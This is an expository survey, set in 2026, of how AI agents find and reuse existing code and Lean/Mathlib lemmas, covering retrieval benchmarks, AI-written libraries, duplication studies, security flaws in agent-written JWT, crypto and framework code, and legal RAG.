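It is important that the filter can return nothing, because an empty list shows the judge that this step needs a different approach. A search engine that always returns ten results gives no sign when the library lacks the needed one. A candidate can also point the judge to another proof. For instance, if a sketch of the polynomial problem began with the textbook's substitution, a stray result about cyclotomic polynomials could prompt a better sketch.

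For the main test, Gao and colleagues took 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib and listed the lemmas their proofs used, grouping lemmas that could replace each other. Each theorem had about three groups on average. In its first ten results, LeanSearch v2 found a lemma from 46.1% of the groups. DIVER, a general retrieval system for queries that need reasoning, found 38.0%, and the best of three existing premise selectors for Lean found 9.3%. The premise selectors were at a disadvantage because they were designed to suggest the next step of a half-finished proof. LeanSearch v2 found everything needed for a complete proof in 30.4% of cases, so a prover would usually have to fill a gap itself.

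Better retrieval led to more proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 graduate-level algebra problems, with eight rounds to correct its errors. It solved 4 without retrieval, 16 with the next-best retriever and 20 with LeanSearch v2. The increase from 4 to 20 is much too large to be luck, though the difference between 16 and 20 could easily be. With only LeanSearch v2's standard mode, the model solved 14, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the standard mode ran only after a failed attempt, while the reasoning mode also supplied lemmas before the first attempt.

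### What search adds for a strong prover

Gao and colleagues note that a capable agent can make up for a weak retriever by rewording its queries, or do without a retriever by proving the lemmas it needs. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from newer models. Agents received 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources, each with an informal proof to translate into Lean. They could run Lean, search and edit files, and use Loogle, a search engine that finds Mathlib declarations by name or by the form of their statement.

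On a sample of 72 tasks, removing Loogle, a specialised search engine, made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44 without it and 43 or 44 with it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 35 without it and 36 to 38 with it. Removing both tools for running Lean reduced their scores to 4 and 1. Being able to check attempts therefore mattered far more than having Loogle. Search may still have mattered, because the agents without Loogle could search files as ordinary text.

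Arnal and colleagues chose theorems that Mathlib did not directly cover, which also limited how much there was to find. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, solved 281 of the 341 tasks. It proved auxiliary lemmas of its own in 93% of those solutions and introduced new definitions in 73%.

A failed search is unlikely to stop a strong agent, which will prove the lemma itself and continue. But if the lemma was already in Mathlib, there are now two versions of it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent this by having one agent, the "library scout", look for existing lemmas so that the others don't formalise them again.

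### Why a correct proof can be hard to reuse

Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof is correct, but other proofs may not be able to use its parts. A proof often establishes intermediate facts with a command called `have`, and these facts exist only inside that proof. If the author makes such a fact a separate lemma instead, anyone can use it.

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) measured how common this and similar habits are. They compared Mathlib with two other libraries in which people review every contribution and four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review.

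| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% | 2.7% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% | 0.8% |
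| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

Inline claims are facts stated inside a proof with `have` or a similar command. "Text used once" is the share of the library's text in declarations that exactly one other declaration uses. A high share suggests that authors have cut long proofs into steps without producing lemmas that several proofs can reuse. Other files can't use a private declaration. An instance registers that an object has a general structure, so that Lean can apply the theorems about that structure automatically. For example, once someone registers that polynomials form a ring, every theorem about rings is available for them.

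The AI-written libraries have more inline claims and private declarations, and fewer instances, than any of the human-written ones. Single-use text separates the two groups less clearly, since FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti are within the human range.

Asher and Pellegrino also measured a collection of one-off proofs that Mathlib's community writes and reviews but keeps outside the main library. These have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, so people also seem to leave facts inside their proofs when they are aiming at a single result. But only 3.3% of the collection's declarations are private and 6.4% are instances, much as in the other human-written libraries, so the one-off purpose doesn't explain why Tau Ceti differs from those libraries on these two measures.

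Other explanations remain possible. The libraries cover different subjects, and contributors have been reorganising Mathlib for years, while the AI-written libraries are new. The numbers for CSLib and CSLib Frontier differ widely even though both cover computer science, but the two libraries also differ in size and aims. Nobody has yet tested whether these numbers improve when someone cleans up a library, or whether they match reviewers' judgement.

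A reviewer can find problems that don't show up in such counts. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had Claude Code formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry about when certain groups attached to a space must be zero. (`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.) They wrote the statement and supplied a textbook proof. Within nine days the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines, which they call remarkable. One of them, an expert on Mathlib, then reviewed it as a contribution to a library.

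Many of the lemmas were too narrow. In some places the agent set out to prove $x = y$, noticed that its proof only needed "if $x = 0$ then $y = 0$", and proved that instead. Other theorems applied only to objects built in one particular way, although they were true in general. Anyone who needs the general version still has to prove it.

The agent's definitions were worse, and the reviewer considered only one of the 62 well done. One duplicated Mathlib's `sheafSections` under a long name that referred to unrelated concepts. Even if someone proves that the two are equal, Lean may not recognise an instance registered for the new name as the same as the instance for the old one, and replacing one name with the other can then break a proof. Another definition just gave `Order.height` a new name. Because the agent wrote it with `def` rather than `abbrev`, Mathlib's theorems about height don't apply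 to it until the user unfolds the definition by hand.

The agent then spent two weeks working through the review. It renamed the files and generalised every theorem the reviewer had specifically listed, but it found almost no others to generalise, and its definitions did not noticeably improve. Ilin and Nugent argue that the agent succeeded where a request had a clear test of completion, such as whether an old name was gone. No such test exists for a good definition, because it has to suit proofs that nobody has written yet.

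This was one project, and the reviewer was also one of its two authors, so 1 in 62 is not an estimate of how often agents write good definitions. But *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) similarly judged in October that AI was still weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs.

### How much AI-written mathematics repeats what exists

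In February 2026, Marcello Paris announced 28,800 lines of Lean on Zulip, the forum where Lean's developers and users meet. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) explained that agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written the code, and listed results that might be useful to Mathlib. The mathematician David Loeffler replied that many of them exactly or nearly duplicated what Mathlib already had, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the transformation law of the Jacobi theta function.

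Loeffler also objected, more seriously, that the supposed formalisation of the transformation law was a definition that stated the law without proving it. Paris answered that the code contained 981 proved theorems, along with about 190 known results stated without proof for the agents to work on later, and that the post was not a request to add anything to Mathlib. Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer speaking personally, said that such code is so easy to generate that it isn't clear why people should spend time reviewing it. Commelin wanted it first to prove useful in projects that build on Mathlib.

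More systematic evidence suggests that exact repetition is uncommon. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI-written formalisations with `exact?`, a Lean tactic that looks for a single existing theorem that proves a statement. The tactic could replace only 2%, 4% and 5% of their proofs with a theorem from Mathlib. But the test doesn't cover definitions, and it misses long proofs that two or three Mathlib lemmas would have shortened, as in the polynomial example.

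Meek and colleagues also tested reuse within a project. Where a textbook result depended on an earlier one, the Lean code mentioned the earlier one in only 48% of cases in one project and 45% in another. Of 30 missing links that they inspected, 24 were missing because the proof reused a Mathlib lemma instead. The AI had proved the result again by a different route in only four.

An agent can also try to write only what Mathlib lacks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and suggest useful lemmas that seemed to be missing. Filtering out false and trivial suggestions left the 4,028 statements on which they tested the seven models, and they released proofs of 1,506. They tidied six of the proved lemmas by hand and submitted them to Mathlib. Reviewers accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and Liu and colleagues did not pursue the other two. One of the accepted lemmas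 states that two random variables that are equal with probability 1 have the same central moments, the sort of fact mathematicians use without comment.

Six hand-picked lemmas are weak evidence about the other 1,500, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may have missed restatements of existing facts. Each proof cost about 46 cents in model fees, not counting reviewers' time. Liu and colleagues argue against submitting the rest in bulk because volunteers would have to decide whether each lemma was new, general enough, well named and in the right file.

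Nor do models necessarily reuse lemmas that they wrote for that purpose. LEGO-Prover, a system for the proof assistant Isabelle, saves the lemmas it proves and retrieves them for later problems. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, ran it with five models on competition problems. In the successful proofs, 346 retrieved lemmas appeared by name at least once, but only four appeared in more than one proof. Most were too specific, such as this one:

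$$\prod_{k<n}\left(2^{2^k}+3^{2^k}\right) = 3^{2^n}-2^{2^n}$$

LEGO-Prover originally outperformed a simpler method with no lemma library, but it used far more computation. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget, LEGO-Prover did worse with three of the models, about the same with one and better with one. Competition problems are self-contained and may have few useful lemmas in common, so a saved library could be more useful in a long mathematical development. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the experiment shows that neither having a lemma library nor scoring higher after adding one is evidence that any of its lemmas are reused.

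### The dispute over AI-written libraries

Kevin Buzzard leads a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In *sloplib*, a Zulip discussion from February, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a large library of poor but correct code on top of Mathlib. He presented this as a question, not a plan, but gave a serious argument for it. The Fermat project needed a lot of theory about elliptic curves, which Mathlib was adding slowly. AI was already solving problems in Lean, but it could not attempt those of the Langlands program, a major area of number theory, because the definitions needed to state them were missing. Buzzard guessed that fewer than 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area. Adding them would take years at Mathlib's pace, but AI might do it in months.

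Several people replied that definitions were exactly what AI should not rush. Buzzard thought people could check the important ones without much effort, but Chris Henson, who mostly works on computer science, found checking AI-written definitions slow. Michael Rothgang said that finding the right definitions is the hardest part of differential geometry, and that the field already had plenty of nearly finished code that someone needed to clean up. Shreyas Srinivas expected many slightly different definitions of the same concept, which users would have to sort through before they could build on anything. Others worried that people would lose the motivation to write a careful version of something if a bad version already existed.

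Joseph Myers objected that if each proof is ten times as long as it should be, and duplication also makes each layer of supporting lemmas ten times as large, then a theorem that rests on $n$ layers needs $10^n$ times as much code. Asher and Pellegrino found a smaller difference for individual proofs. The median proof is 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols of code) long in the AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. Their figures don't measure how much duplication builds up from one layer to the next.

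Alex Kontorovich was more optimistic and expected that other agents could shorten and reorganise the code. Kontorovich also passed on Christian Szegedy's argument that AI could correct its wrong definitions as mathematicians do, who also get them wrong at first and find out when later theorems don't work.

By the autumn, people had built much of what Buzzard described. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and about fourteen million lines. That is about six times the size of Mathlib. Missing theory is no longer the obstacle it was in February, at least for a well-funded project with a known proof to follow. Krippendorf and colleagues note that the work built in part on Buzzard's community project, so it isn't evidence that AI can manage without carefully designed foundations.

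Mathlib has also kept growing. Krippendorf and colleagues report that it had 289,120 theorems on 24 September 2026, about a quarter more than Rothgang counted eleven months earlier. Its maintainers manage the growth with linters, a deprecation system for changes that would break other people's code, and work to shorten compile times (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). But in *Lean Pool* (2026), Ilin, who also co-wrote the critical review of Claude's definitions, considers the growth far too slow for research mathematics and blames strict human review.

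Ilin's alternative is Lean Pool, an archive of finished formalisations that AI agents collect and maintain. In September it held 211 projects with 3.2 million lines of code. People wrote 70 of the projects, AI wrote 102, and people and AI wrote the other 39 together. The archive partly answers Buzzard's question about how such a library might collapse. When it moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of the 191 projects then in it stopped compiling. Agents repaired them, with some follow-up work, and the whole archive compiled again. Agents have also removed tens of thousands of lines by shortening proofs.

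Reducing the price of review has been harder. Language models check whether each project's statements match its claims, and have found faults such as duplicate definitions. Ilin puts the median price of the early AI reviews at 20 cents, but the price of six later ones at about 89 dollars. AI wrote nearly all of Ilin's paper apart from one page, and nobody independently checked whether the reviews were accurate.

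Because Lean Pool keeps its projects separate, two of them can define the same concept differently. Tau Ceti instead combines AI-written contributions into a single library on top of Mathlib, following plans that people write, and its AI reviewers are supposed to check that new code reuses what exists. Its developers say they don't aim to curate mathematics as a human-authored library can. The library has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib but only 44% more declarations. It is closer to the human-written libraries than CSLib Frontier and Atlas are in its use of inline claims and private declarations, which suggests that some AI-written code can be easier to reuse than other AI-written code.

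Which approach is better depends on what the library is for. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a correct statement and a proof that Lean accepts, and it hardly matters if the proof is long and its lemmas are useless elsewhere. But poor definitions keep making extra work for someone who wants to prove the next theorem. An agent can search a large, messy archive more easily than a person can, and Ilin and Nugent accept that even over-specific lemmas could be useful there.

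*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people check that each formal statement has the intended meaning, but nobody reads the proofs. This would save most of the reading. The check would catch wrong definitions, but not necessarily ones that Mathlib already has under another name. Reviewers would still have to search the library to find those.

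## Finding and using code that already exists

In Lean, a duplicate definition causes trouble as soon as someone tries to apply an existing theorem to it, but duplicate code in an ordinary program can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the charity's program already has a function that reads the bank's date format, and an agent adding a monthly report writes a second one. Both work, and every test passes. Then the bank changes the format, someone updates only the first function, and the report starts putting payments in the wrong month.

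An agent can avoid this by searching the project and outside libraries for existing code before writing its own. Ordinary tests don't measure whether it searched, so researchers have to check that separately.

### Reuse within a project

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark built from five widely used Python libraries. It has 75 chains of five tasks. In each task, an agent adds a file of new functions to one of the libraries, and the file stays there for the rest of the chain. Each task starts a fresh session with no memory of the earlier ones. From the second task on, the instructions list the functions the agent wrote earlier in the chain and encourage it to reuse them. The instructions never name the useful functions in the original library, so the agent has to find those itself.

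Ma and colleagues mapped the calls between functions in each library to decide which functions a good solution would call. GPT-5.6 Sol used the map to pick a few related functions, then wrote a task that needed them and a reference solution that called them. The task's targets are the functions that the reference solution calls. Tasks after the first have on average 1.9 targets in the original library and 2.4 among the functions the agent wrote earlier. The agent's own functions aren't strictly vetted artifacts, because nobody else has checked them, but calling them still prevents duplication.

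For each task, Ma and colleagues computed

$$\text{reuse rate} = \frac{\text{targets that the new code calls}}{\text{all targets}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets that the agent read during the task}}{\text{all targets}}$$

Ma and colleagues counted a function as read if even one line of it was read. They counted new code as re-implementing a target if it didn't call the target but called at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. For example, if a target calls five functions, new code that calls four of them but not the target has probably rebuilt its logic. They applied this test only to targets that call at least three functions, and counted a chain as duplicated from its first re-implementation onwards.

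They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two sets of tools. One set, mini-SWE-agent, only lets a model run shell commands. The other, OpenCode, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. These are the averages over the eight combinations, which worked through 3,000 tasks in all:

| | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
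| Library targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions called | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The share of tests passed barely moved.

As a chain of tasks went on, agents read much less of the library but called nearly as many of its functions. In the fifth task, they must have called at least a quarter of the library targets without reading them in that session. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents had seen those functions used in their own earlier files.

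In every combination, the agents read at least 98.9% of the targets that were their own functions, but they called only 67.0% to 86.4%. A better search tool can help when an agent never finds the code, but not when it reads the code and then writes it again.

One chain used seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. In the fourth task, an agent wrote a function that subtracts each category's average from the numbers in that category. The fifth task needed the same calculation, and the instructions listed the function. The agent read all of the function's code but rewrote the calculation from scratch, possibly in part because the function returned plain rows of values that a caller would have had to sort back into categories. The agent's solution passed all ten tests but was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution.

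The rise in duplicated chains is less alarming than it looks. A chain never loses the label, so the share could only go up. If every task had the same 13.8% chance of adding a re-implementation, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 \approx 52\%$$

of chains would contain one after five tasks, close to the measured 50.8%. So duplicates build up at a roughly steady rate, and these figures don't show that agents add them more often in later tasks. The fall in reuse of the agents' own functions is better evidence that something gets worse.

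Ma and colleagues then varied what the instructions said about earlier tasks, using Qwen3.7-plus with OpenCode. The earlier files were in the project in every case.

| Note about earlier tasks | Own functions called | Library targets read | Duplicated chains after five tasks | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
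| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Giving the agent a list of interfaces (each function's name, inputs, outputs and behaviour) more than doubled reuse, while giving it the full source code did no better than giving it neither. However, the note with the interfaces also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, and the note with the source code did not. That encouragement could account for some or all of the gain, even though all three versions included a general instruction to reuse existing modules where it makes sense. An experiment that gave the list without the encouragement would settle this.

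With the list, however, the agent opened about half as many files as it did with no note and called 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. An agent with a list of some useful functions seems to search less for others, so a project that keeps such a list should probably include the older code too.

Ma and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. A model wrote the reference solutions under instructions to reuse code, so a good programmer might reasonably not have used some of the targets.

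### What a library adds

In RepoReuse, the model that reused the most code also passed the most tests, but a stronger model could be better at both. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with and without a library. Its benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, has 242 programming problems in 15 groups, each corresponding to one established library, such as clap, which Rust programs use to process the options users type after a command. For each group, an AI designer is told what a library must do, then chooses the interface and writes the library. Three less capable models then try to solve the problems with the AI-written library, the established one, or none.

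A program's score combines correctness and simplicity:

$$\text{score} = 100\, q^2 \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \min\left(\frac{m(\text{reference})}{m(\text{program})},\ 1\right)$$

Here $q$ is the share of tests passed, and $m$ runs over four measures of size and complexity, such as lines of code. The reference is a program that experts wrote with the established library. A program twice as large as the reference on every measure has a simplicity $\rho$ of 0.5.

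| Library available | Tests passed | Simplicity (out of 100) | Score | Model fees per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 | $0.10 |
| Established library | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 | $0.24 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 | $0.17 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 | $0.18 |

The models passed about as many tests without a library as with one. The measured benefit of a library was simpler programs, but getting it from an established library more than doubled the models' fees. In the earlier cost comparison, this means accepting higher fitting costs in the hope of lower upkeep costs. On three of the fifteen tasks, the models scored better with no library than with the established one. A badly designed library can also be worse than none, and the ones DeepSeek V4 Pro designed were worse on average.

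This doesn't mean that libraries leave correctness unchanged in general. Orlanski and colleagues chose only problems that a model could solve without a library, which excludes jobs that a model couldn't realistically do from scratch. Their tests also don't measure security, speed or how well a program holds up over years of changes.

Even with an established library, the programs were much more complicated than the experts' versions. Models often rebuilt things that a library already offered. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that used AI-written libraries, failed some tests and were longer than the reference. In 64% of them, they attributed the extra code mainly to an interface that was too rigid or took too much code to use. The library lacked the needed capability in only 14%. An agent that reads a function and then rewrites it may therefore have found the function awkward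 to call, which is perhaps what happened in the seaborn example.

A companion test, LibraryUseBench, gives eight models the established libraries and a short prompt to use them and write little code. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 66.9. Orlanski and colleagues studied GPT-5.6 Luna more closely and found that, with the short prompt, it didn't open the library at all in 24% of its attempts. It also searched for names it already expected to find, so it missed features it didn't remember. A prover has the same problem when it needs a theorem about cyclotomic polynomials but doesn't search for "cyclotomic".

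A more detailed prompt telling Luna to read the documentation and write only a thin layer over the library raised its simplicity score from 48.7 to 60.4 and left the share of tests passed about the same. More reasoning mainly improved correctness. At low effort Luna read two of the library's files and passed 51.4% of tests, while at high effort it read 15 and passed 84.5%. These results suggest that models leave library features unused partly because they aren't prompted to look for them.

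### What agents do in real projects

Agents working for real users seldom add a library to a project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents. The projects were public, had at least 100 stars on GitHub, and used TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go or C#. In 29.5% of the pull requests the agent wrote a line importing a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency.

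The 29.5% includes libraries that come with the programming language but leaves out every change that used a library the file had already imported, because Twist and Zhang could see only the lines that agents added. Rates varied by language, from 12.6% for Go to 45.5% for C#. Twist and Zhang say that no baseline exists for how often a programmer should import a library, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether agents do it too rarely. Agents may add few new dependencies because they rewrite what they should install, or because mature projects already have what they need. Twist and Zhang suggest a third possibility, that agents have trouble installing packages.

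When agents did add dependencies, they gave a version for 75% of them. Twist and Zhang counted ranges such as "1.0 or later" as well as exact versions, so this measure is less strict than pinning.

New projects give an agent more freedom. In February, Ong and Vikati (2026) of Amplifying, a company that studies which tools coding agents choose, published *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" in four small starter projects. Of the 2,073 answers with a clear main choice, 252 (12%) were custom code instead of a named product. The share was 69% for feature flags, which turn parts of a program on for some users and not others, and 9% for payments. When Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of the 252 custom-code answers by hand, they found that about 80% were built from scratch.

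OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, behaves similarly. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave both agents the same requests in March, using a different set of 12 categories. Claude Code built its own solution 33% of the time and Codex 28%. The large difference from February's 12% shows how much these totals depend on the requests.

Repeating the same requests with newer models is more informative. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from July 2026, reports that custom code made up 11% of choices by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.7% by Opus 4.6, 20.5% by Opus 4.8 and 21.4% by Fable 5. The change was clearest for caching, which means keeping recent results in memory so that a program needn't compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 57% of its answers. For payments, though, Fable 5 always chose the company Stripe.

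Custom code was often a sensible choice in these projects. Fable explained in one answer that a cache in the program's own memory suits a program that runs as a single process. For all 16 of its custom caches, Fable named Redis, a widely used data store, as the replacement when the project outgrows them. In another answer, it wrote its own login system because the alternative, Supabase, needs an account that only the user can create. Amplifying considers a custom cache fine but recommends a second look at custom authentication.

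Systems counted as "custom" can also use existing code for the difficult parts. In February, the custom login systems for Python used existing libraries to hash passwords and sign tokens, but didn't use an outside login service. The figures measure how often an agent chooses a named product, which is only loosely related to how often it reuses vetted code.

GitClear, another company, looks for duplication in code that people and agents have written. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear and GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found 81% more duplication than before AI assistants became common. They counted any repeated run of five or more meaningful lines as duplication. Moved code, often a sign that someone is reorganising it for others to share, fell by 70%, and calls to other functions fell by 35%.

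In an earlier analysis of 211 million lines of code, copied code rose from 8% to 18% of changes, while moved code fell from 25% to under 10%, according to GitClear's *AI Research Background*. LeadDev also reported an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024, but that figure counts only blocks that repeat nearby code, so it can't be combined with the 81% figure.

These trends fit the RepoReuse results, but they compare different periods rather than AI-written code with human-written code. AI assisted only about a quarter of the changes in the 2026 analysis, and programming changed in other ways over the same years. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that duplication had recently been growing more slowly.

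Both companies sell such measurements. Amplifying (2026) offers to show tool makers when agents choose their products and how to be chosen more often, and GitClear's *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics* advertises reports on how much duplicate code AI assistants add to a team's projects. Amplifying benefits if vendors worry about agents that build instead of buying, and GitClear if managers worry about duplication. Their counts are still worth considering, but these incentives are a reason to rely on them less than on RepoReuse, whose definitions and limits are easier to check.

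### Code that protects secrets

For security, the details that a library takes care of can matter more than the length of the program. One example is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which lets a website recognise a user who has already logged in. A token has a header that names the signing method, a payload with facts such as the user's identity, and a signature. With a common method, the server computes

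$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(\text{secret},\ \text{header}.\text{payload})$$

where HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a message with a secret key. When the token comes back, the server computes the signature again and compares the two. Someone who changes the payload without knowing the secret can't produce a matching signature.

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) describes an April test in which each agent built the same web application six times, three times in each of two frameworks. Ong and Vikati told the agents to use JWTs but not how to make them. Claude Code used a JWT library every time, while Codex wrote the signing code itself in at least two of its six sessions.

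Ong and Vikati found two faults in the hand-written Python version. First, it compared signatures with Python's ordinary equality test, which can take slightly longer when more of the signature is right. In theory an attacker could use these timing differences to work out a valid signature, though this is difficult over a network. Second, the code ignored the signing method named in the header. Ong and Vikati warn that an attacker could send a token that names "none" as its method and carries no valid signature. But this attack works only if the server uses the header to choose how to check the token. If the code always computes HMAC-SHA256, as their description suggests, it will reject such a token. The unsafe comparison is therefore the clearer fault, and the hand-written Node.js version did not have it.

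None of the automatic checks exposed either problem. The Python session with hand-written tokens passed 92% of the tests of stated requirements, the same as Codex's other two Python sessions, and the code scanners found nothing in any session. To find the problems, a person would have had to read the signing code and know about timing attacks. Using a maintained library reduces the need for this review, because other people have probably already checked it for such faults.

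For passwords, Claude Code installed a hashing package called bcrypt, while Codex called the hashing functions that come with Python and Node.js. Ong and Vikati consider both methods cryptographically sound. A language's standard library is also vetted, so an agent can use it to avoid the risk of a compromised outside package without inventing its own cryptography. For JWTs, Codex used a vetted HMAC function but wrote all the code around it, and the fault was in that code.

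Using a library still requires care. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for 240 encryption programs, and told them in every prompt to use an existing Rust library. The faults in these programs were therefore in how the models used vetted code, not in ciphers they had written themselves.

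Only 56 of the programs, or 23.3%, compiled. Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41.3% of the failures to calls to functions that don't exist. Their examples include `generate_nonce`, but one of the programs that compiled calls a function of that name, so some of these failures may have come from calling real functions incorrectly. A compiler catches both kinds of error before they can do harm.

Two of the 56 compiled programs had critical flaws. One contained its secret key in the source code, where anyone with the code could read it. The other encrypted two messages with the same nonce, a number that must be used only once with each key. Reusing a nonce can reveal how the messages are related and may let an attacker forge new ones. The library generates good nonces, but neither it nor the compiler stops a program from reusing one.

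Elsayed and colleagues also report vulnerabilities in 57% of the compiled programs. Nearly all of this figure comes from a less serious problem, in which 32 programs would crash on an error, such as a damaged message, instead of handling it. The models are well behind those of late 2026 and had no chance to compile and correct their code. Elsayed and colleagues took ten samples for each of 24 combinations of model, cipher and prompt, using a setting meant to make each model repeat its most likely answer. Many samples may have been near copies, so the evidence could be closer to 24 independent attempts than to 240.

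In both studies the established cryptographic functions worked as intended, and the faults were in the code that connected them to the rest of the program. When a library also covers that connecting code, as a JWT library does, the agent has less to get wrong.

### Rebuilding a whole framework

An agent can also replace a library that thousands of programs already use. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, developed by Vercel. In February 2026, Vercel's competitor Cloudflare announced vinext, which offers programmers the same functions but has different code underneath. *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext* reports that one engineer built it with AI in a week for about $1,100.

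Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, soon announced that the company had found and confirmed seven vulnerabilities in vinext: two critical, two high, two medium and one low. Vercel had an obvious interest in the result, but the security company Hacktron also found flaws. Its founders, Pedhapati and Jaiswal, ran its AI tool on vinext, checked the 45 findings by hand and kept 24, including four they rated critical. Hacktron sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest too, but Pedhapati and Jaiswal report that Cloudflare fixed the issues.

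Pedhapati and Jaiswal attribute the flaws to how the AI knew when it was finished. Most of the tests that guided it checked that vinext did what Next.js does in normal use. People had also found and fixed security holes in Next.js over the years, and a new implementation doesn't inherit those fixes unless a test or document mentions them.

Pedhapati and Jaiswal's best example is a cache. Suppose a site fetches each user's profile from an internal service and keeps the answer for a minute. Next.js keeps requests that carry login details out of the cache that all users share. They say this rule came from incidents on live websites and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Without that information, the AI left the rule out of vinext. As a result, vinext treated two users' requests for "my profile" at the same address as the same request, so the second user could receive the first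 one's data.

Some of the other flaws were ordinary mistakes in new code. One could give users who sent requests at the same moment each other's login sessions, and the tests had missed it because they sent one request at a time. Another could let a visitor reach a protected page without logging in, because the part of vinext that checked logins and the part that chose the page could interpret the same web address differently. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that first versions written by people are just as fragile. The case is therefore better evidence against trusting any new framework too early than against AI-written code in particular.

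Three months later, vinext had the advantage. In May 2026 the developers of Next.js and of React, the library beneath it, disclosed a batch of vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* lists twelve, six of them high in severity. Even after years of use and repair, Next.js still had three of those six, which let a visitor bypass middleware, the code that often checks logins. Several of the flaws in vinext had done the same.

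Cloudflare said that the latest version of vinext had none of the listed vulnerabilities because it is built differently and leaves out some of the features involved, such as one method of resuming a partly prepared page. This is a benefit of writing something new, since separate code doesn't automatically share the original's mistakes and attackers can't exploit a feature it lacks. But Cloudflare was describing its own product, and the list came from people looking for flaws in Next.js and React. That list would not include a flaw that exists only in vinext, so readers can't use it to tell which framework is safer.

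## Answering from retrieved documents in law, medicine and technical standards

In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a model has to read a statute or clinical guideline before using it in an answer, so it can misread the document even when the search has found the right one. Reusing a library function doesn't carry this risk, because the program runs the function's code directly.

Suppose someone in Michigan who has lost their job was once overpaid in food stamps, and asks an assistant whether the state can take the excess out of their unemployment benefits. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put this question to legal research tools for state after state. They count "no" as the right answer for Michigan because they found no statute that gives the state this power. A RAG system can fail on this question in four ways.

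There may be no suitable document to retrieve. The deduction is unavailable in Michigan because no statute allows it, even if none forbids it. The system has to search the whole code and report that it found no statute allowing the deduction, which is difficult if it always passes its closest matches to the model.

The search may return the wrong document. When Afane and colleagues asked whether Alaska allows the deduction, Westlaw's AI tool wrongly answered yes, citing provisions on food stamp recovery and child support. West Virginia does have a statute that allows the deduction, and its wording would match the question well.

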